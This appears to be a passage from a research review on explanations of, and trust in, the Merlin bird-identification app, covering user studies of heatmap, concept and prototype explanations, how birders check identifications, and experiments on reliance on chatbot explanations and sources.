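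Real prototype explanations are also much more complicated than the simple drawing that five Merlin users found cluttered, so they would probably seem even more cluttered. For a single answer, ProtoPNet produces ten prototypes, the photos they came from, heatmaps of the matching regions, similarity scores and weights. The HIVE team left out most of the technical details after pilot tests. ProtoTree's model for the same birds had 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in the pilot tests. The team therefore asked participants to make only the last two decisions themselves.

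The mock-ups may also have made mistakes easier to notice. One had a box around part of a tree, an obvious sign of a mistake. Real explanations of wrong answers can be more convincing, as they often were in HIVE.

The 14 participants' preference gives researchers a good idea of what to aim for, but it isn't evidence that an existing prototype method would work in Merlin. The criticisms of heatmaps have the same limitation, since a finer drawing might have satisfied some of the ten people who found them too coarse.

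### How many concepts can people use?

Many real methods for producing concept explanations need a separate set of photos in which people have labeled the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Fong co-authored, found that the choice of photos can change the explanation completely. When a model predicted "hockey arena", the explanation included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one set of photos, and "plaything" and "road" with another.

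Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder for a model to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. For the Caltech-UCSD bird photos, the median score for recognizing concepts was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for recognizing species. A model that is much worse at recognizing eyebrows than wrens probably doesn't identify wrens by first recognizing their eyebrows. The gap is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair to the concepts, because they were tested with a simple classifier built on a general-purpose network, while the species scores came from the model being explained.

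The paper's experiment with people used photos of scenes such as bedrooms, not birds. It involved 125 Mechanical Turk workers, divided into four groups. Three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were in the photo. As they did so, the page calculated a score for each of four possible scenes, and people then had to choose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photos for each scene instead. The results were:

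| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people recognized | Median time per photo | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, the last column is based on the scene with the highest score, given the concepts people had marked.)

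With longer lists, the workers took more time and recognized a smaller share of the concepts, but were no better at predicting the model's answer. They also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one explained correctly. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. This is a rough limit, because the study offered no option between 32 and 64, and people might have chosen differently if the longer explanations had been more accurate. But a well-known concept method for birds uses 112, far more than most people seem to want.

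People's opinion of an explanation is not a reliable guide to how well they can use it, which is a reason to be careful with the Merlin users' preferences. Many of them found example photos uninformative, yet in this experiment examples were almost as good as concepts for predicting the model's answer, and much quicker. This may not hold for birds, since it is easier to see what ten bedrooms have in common than how two wren species differ.

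### Labels, sliders and editable photos

Some Merlin users complained about how much an explanation showed at once. *Interactivity x Explainability*, a 2025 study by Indu Panigrahi with Kim, Fong, Russakovsky and three others, tested whether interactive explanations could help. It covered heatmap, concept and prototype explanations. The concept explanations used bars instead of numbers, partly because Merlin users had disliked the numbers.

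Each kind of explanation came in a static version and three interactive ones, again making twelve mock-ups. One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. In another, hovering over a heatmap or prototype showed the name of the nearest part of the bird, and hovering over a concept showed a dot where the part was. The last version let users edit the photo, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

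The 24 participants tried all twelve mock-ups, spending about two minutes on each, and identified the parts of the bird it showed as most and least important. They significantly preferred the hover labels to the static versions, both in general and for learning about a new species. This supports showing labels only on request, as the proposed Merlin design would. But the mock-ups' labels only named a part, such as the wing, while the Merlin design would also describe what is distinctive about it.

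Editable photos had more mixed results. Twelve participants found them overwhelming. Users could change six features, each with two options, which made 64 possible versions of a photo, and they struggled to tell which change had caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, they made one change at a time and usually undid it before trying another. The study recommends that designers restrict users to one change at a time, limit the number of possible changes, and provide a good static view for people who don't want to interact.

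But editing also helped some people correct their misunderstandings. Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept explanations, in which a line through a concept meant it wasn't in the photo. Six of them reached a more accurate interpretation by changing the bird and watching what happened to the bars. Twenty participants said editing was useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Participants' ratings of how well each version helped them understand the model did not differ significantly, but a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest difference.

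All the participants had academic or research affiliations, so they may have been more willing than most Merlin users to experiment with an explanation. The study also used mock-ups, although the heatmaps came from a real bird classifier. The team chose only clear photos of a single bird that the classifier had identified correctly with confidence above 0.99 (Panigrahi 2025, supplementary material). Participants therefore never saw a mistake like the one with the Marsh Wren, so the study didn't test whether a label or an editable photo would help them notice one.

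## When users trusted the app and when they checked it

Kim and colleagues report in the FAccT paper that nearly all the participants trusted Merlin. Even so, many checked an identification before accepting it, and some wouldn't have used the app when more was at stake.

### A model of trust from management research

After reading five transcripts, the team chose a model of trust between people in organizations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They used it to build a codebook and code all 20 interviews. In this model, people first judge whether someone is competent (ability), keeps to acceptable principles (integrity) and means well (benevolence). Favorable judgments lead to trust, which Mayer and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other person does. Trust leads people to take a risk, such as handing over a task, and the result affects how they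 judge that person in future.

Software has no principles or intentions, so Kim and colleagues adapted the three judgments using Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation. They took ability to mean how well the app performs, integrity to mean how it produces its answers, and benevolence to mean why its developers built it. They also looked at two behaviors that can follow from trust, using the app at all and accepting a particular identification.

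Fong and colleagues separated trust from reliance and confidence. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior, so a birder who records whatever species Merlin names is relying on it, even if they have doubts. Trust also requires something to lose, so someone who expects Merlin to be right but has nothing at stake has confidence in it, not trust. By these definitions, many experiments on "trust in AI" actually measure reliance, by counting how often people follow an AI's advice, or confidence, by asking for trust ratings when nothing is at stake.

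### Is it trust if little is at stake?

Kim and colleagues argue that "trust" is the right word even for a bird app. Participants expected Merlin to help them, knew it could be wrong, and had something to lose if it was. Eleven said a failure would disappoint or frustrate them because they cared about identifying birds correctly. Two worried that misidentified sightings could mislead other people and harm science and conservation.

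This fits the group as a whole better than it fits some of its members. Eight participants said they would lose "nothing material", and five of them are not among the 11 who would be disappointed. By the paper's definition, those five may have had confidence in Merlin rather than trust. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes varied from person to person.

### Trust in the app as a whole

Most participants thought Merlin was right 9 or 10 times out of 10. One person said Sound ID often made mistakes, and another was disappointed with Photo ID. Kim and colleagues thought the majority's estimate was reasonable, partly because a developer had said in 2016 that Photo ID was about 90% accurate on good photos.

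Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* gives better evidence from a later field test, in which people and Merlin carried out 144 counts side by side in 2023. Merlin's identifications were correct 86% of the time, so the participants' estimate was only slightly too high. People were correct 92% of the time and made 382 detections, compared with Merlin's 222. A user who judges the app only by the names on the screen won't notice the birds it missed. Two devices running Merlin at the same time also produced different lists of species in 57% of the counts.

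Participants judged integrity by the reputation of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. At least 14 knew that the lab had developed Merlin, and one advised anyone who wanted to learn about a bird to "just go straight to Cornell". Participants didn't know how the app worked because the lab hadn't published this, so they relied on its reputation instead. That reputation is a sensible guide to whether the developers know about birds, but users can't work out from it which birds the model gets wrong.

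Users judged Merlin's benevolence by the reputation of the birding community, where one person said "everybody is trying to be accurate". Another contrasted Merlin with voice assistants, which they found "creepy". There is less evidence on benevolence, because the published interview questions don't cover it and the paper names only four people who brought it up.

### Checking single identifications

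Participants were more cautious when they described particular birds. Six used rules of thumb to decide how much to trust an answer. They more readily accepted a species that was common in the area, and were more skeptical about birds that are hard to tell apart, such as the many small brown ones.

Three users compared their photo or recording with the reference material in the app. One checked whether features such as bill shape matched. Another played Merlin's sample recordings one by one until they found the exact sound they had heard. Five used other sources, for example by looking for a bird that Sound ID had detected or asking more experienced birders. One found people through local eBird checklists and wrote to them on Facebook or LinkedIn.

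Four participants disregarded identifications they couldn't confirm. One never added a bird to their personal records on the strength of Sound ID alone.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a gap between general trust and behavior, but the two are consistent. Someone who thinks an app is right nine times out of ten still has good reason to look for its mistakes, and can use rules of thumb about rarity and difficulty to find them.

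The rule about difficulty works only if the birds that are hard for people are also hard for Merlin. But Kim and colleagues point out that image models often make different mistakes from people, and Sound ID can too. Goodman mentions that it identified a red squirrel as a Hairy Woodpecker and loud birders as Fish Crows.

### Why a rare bird deserves more doubt

The rule about rarity has a mathematical basis, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose two species have similar songs, and birders in one area hear 980 of the common species for every 20 of the rare one. Suppose also that an app going by sound alone picks the right one of the two 90% of the time. It will correctly identify 18 of the 20 rare birds, but it will also mistake 98 of the 980 common birds for the rare species. It therefore reports the rare species 116 times and is right 18 times:

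$$P(\text{rare bird} \mid \text{app reports rare bird}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

An app that is 90% accurate overall can be right 882 out of 884 times when it reports the common species, but wrong about five out of six of the rare birds it reports.

This reasoning counts the same evidence twice if the app has already allowed for location and season. Suppose a very clear recording favors the rare species by 98 to 1, but the odds against meeting that species are 49 to 1. Together these give odds of 2 to 1 that the bird is the rare species, a 67% chance. If the app has already done this calculation and the birder discounts its answer for rarity again, they will put the chance at only 4% and reject an identification that is probably right.

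How far this applies to Merlin depends on how the app uses location. The conservation organization Audubon reported in *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* (2023) that location narrows the possible identifications to birds that occur in the area. If that is all the app does with location, users should still be more skeptical when it identifies an uncommon local bird than a common one. They should be even more skeptical when location is switched off. eBird tells users never to report birds from recordings marked "Location Unknown".

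### Deciding whether to use the app

In ordinary birding, participants used Merlin whenever they had the chance, and none described deciding against it. The app is free and users can reject a wrong answer, so the interviewer asked about two imaginary situations with more at stake. In one, a vet must know a sick bird's species to choose a treatment but can't identify it. In the other, the participant can win or lose money on a game show by identifying birds, using only one resource, such as Merlin, a field guide or the internet.

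Opinions on the sick bird varied. One participant would recommend using Merlin to get "into the right ballpark", followed by a "triple check". Another reasoned that a bird neither they nor the vet could identify would probably be too hard for Merlin as well. A participant who works with AI doubted that the training photos included many sick birds and said, "I can totally see it doing something crazy."

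On the game show, three people would use Merlin if they had to answer quickly, but would otherwise prefer a good field guide or other birders. Four would use it for sounds, which are hard to look up in a book. Others chose it because it was familiar and easy.

The scenarios don't isolate the effect of higher stakes. The sick bird is also harder to identify than a typical bird, and the game show rules out the checks people normally make. Participants mostly cited difficulty, time or the available alternatives as their reasons, rather than how much they could lose.

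### Why knowledge of birds mattered most

Three beginners said they knew too little about birds to tell whether Merlin was wrong. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but added that they wouldn't recognize its mistakes. Two of the three work with or study AI, but that didn't help them tell when the app was wrong. Beginners take a mistake they don't notice for another success, so experience can't correct their trust in the usual way.

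The difference between beginners and more knowledgeable users may be large. In the paper's lists of participants, 11 of the 13 people with medium or high knowledge of birds used at least one of the rules of thumb or checks described above, but only one of the seven beginners did. Others may have checked without mentioning it, but the pattern is clear in this small sample. Only people with medium knowledge described comparing a photo with reference photos, even though Kim and colleagues say this doesn't strictly require knowledge of birds.

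Kim and colleagues were surprised by how much this mattered, because research on trust in AI had rarely discussed it. They suggest that most AI products are either for everyone and need no expertise, or only for experts. Merlin is an expert tool that beginners also use. The researchers recommend that developers find out how experts check an AI's answers and build those checks into the product for everyone. eBird's guidance already describes several of them, including comparing the recording with Merlin's examples, considering the range map, habitat and season, and trying to see the bird.

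### Fifteen factors and four recommendations

Kim and colleagues group the influences on trust that they observed as follows:

| Human | AI | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Ability | How hard the task is |
| Being able to judge single answers | Integrity | Risks and benefits, as the user sees them |
| Being able to judge how good the AI is overall | Benevolence | Other features of the situation |
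| Being able to use the AI | Popularity | Reputation of the domain |
| | Familiarity | Reputation of the developers |
| | Ease of use | |

The list is unranked, and some factors rest on very little evidence. For example, only one person mentioned Merlin's popularity. The factors also affect each other, as when Cornell's reputation led people to believe in the app's integrity.

The paper recommends that researchers define trust and make sure that trust is what they are studying. It also recommends examining trust together with what leads to it, its context and the behavior that follows. Researchers should consider human, AI and context factors together, including how they interact.

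These findings come from one app and rely on what people who were still using it said they do. The findings also can't show how trust develops over time.

### Unchecked identifications on eBird

The interviews also give little idea of what happens when people don't check. eBird's volunteer reviewers, who assess unusual sightings, see more of the resulting errors. One reviewer in Maryland told Audubon in 2023 that he might ask for more evidence on up to 50 reports in a typical migration season. His workload had since grown dramatically, which he attributed to people relying on Sound ID. Merlin's mistakes had led to reports of a Little Ringed Plover, native to Europe, in Arkansas and a South American jay in a Michigan backyard.

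Experts worry more about plausible mistakes. The Philadelphia Vireo sounds so much like the more common Red-eyed Vireo that even experienced birders struggle to tell them apart. Their songs differ partly in rhythm, but Sound ID analyzes sound in three-second pieces. Reports of Philadelphia Vireos have increased sharply. Merlin's project manager replied that birders had probably been overlooking the species, so some of the increase may correct earlier undercounting. At the time, Cornell didn't yet know whether Merlin had affected the quality of eBird's data.

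Other reviewers describe the same problem. Marie Hosch told 10,000 Birds that the biggest recurring mistake was assuming Sound ID is always correct. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID*, a post for Wisconsin birders, says that "Merlin IDed it" is not a valid comment on a flagged record. It adds that 20 detections are no better than one, because whatever caused one misidentification can cause it repeatedly.

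Reviewers mainly see the reports that cause trouble, so they can't tell what share of users fail to check the app. But their accounts are a good reason not to assume that most Merlin users are as careful as the people interviewed.

### Do people who trust AI more check it less?

Twenty interviews with people who nearly all trusted the app aren't enough to answer this question, and recent studies of chatbots have had different results. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them daily users. About two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and this had no detectable correlation with their trust in chatbots (0.01). That fits the Merlin interviews, but the survey measured trust and checking with only one question each. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer throughout, the correlation became −0.12. This was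 still not statistically significant, but a weak link between trust and less checking remains quite possible.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which websites 199 people visited while they answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer other sources and agreed with more of the wrong answers. Checking was largely a habit, with 82 people visiting websites other than AI tools for every question and 63 for none.

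As with Merlin, people were less likely to accept an answer if they thought the question was hard for the AI. But this led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so discovering mistakes may have lowered it. Their records of what people did are still stronger evidence than what people say about themselves.

Like the Merlin interviews, studies of everyday AI use show that checking depends on the situation. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 38% of chatbot users said they always checked answers, 51% sometimes did and 11% never did. They were more likely to check when a mistake would matter, as in university work. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind people who use AI to interpret images preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools for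 items such as medication labels.

### Explanations and reliance on language models

Some Merlin users had feared that explanations would make wrong answers more convincing. Kim and Russakovsky later studied this with language models, working with Vaughan, Liao and Lombrozo but not Fong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), they first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then ran an experiment with 308 others. "Explanation" here means the supporting details a chatbot gives for its answer, which may not reflect how the model reached it.

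Each person in the experiment answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. The team varied whether Theta's response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. People agreed with Theta this often:

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
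| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants rely on Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they made participants more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study answered correctly.

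Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. So an explanation can help people catch a mistake if it contains something they can recognize as wrong. A Merlin user who knows nothing about wrens would not recognize a false statement about a wren's eyebrow.

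The experiment was artificial in some ways. Theta was much less accurate than current chatbots, and people saw a single prepared response and couldn't search the web themselves. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links chatbots provide.

Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. People opened them in about 26% of cases in the online experiment, compared with 64% in the earlier sessions, when a researcher was watching. The Merlin users also described their checking to a researcher, and may have made it sound more regular than it was.
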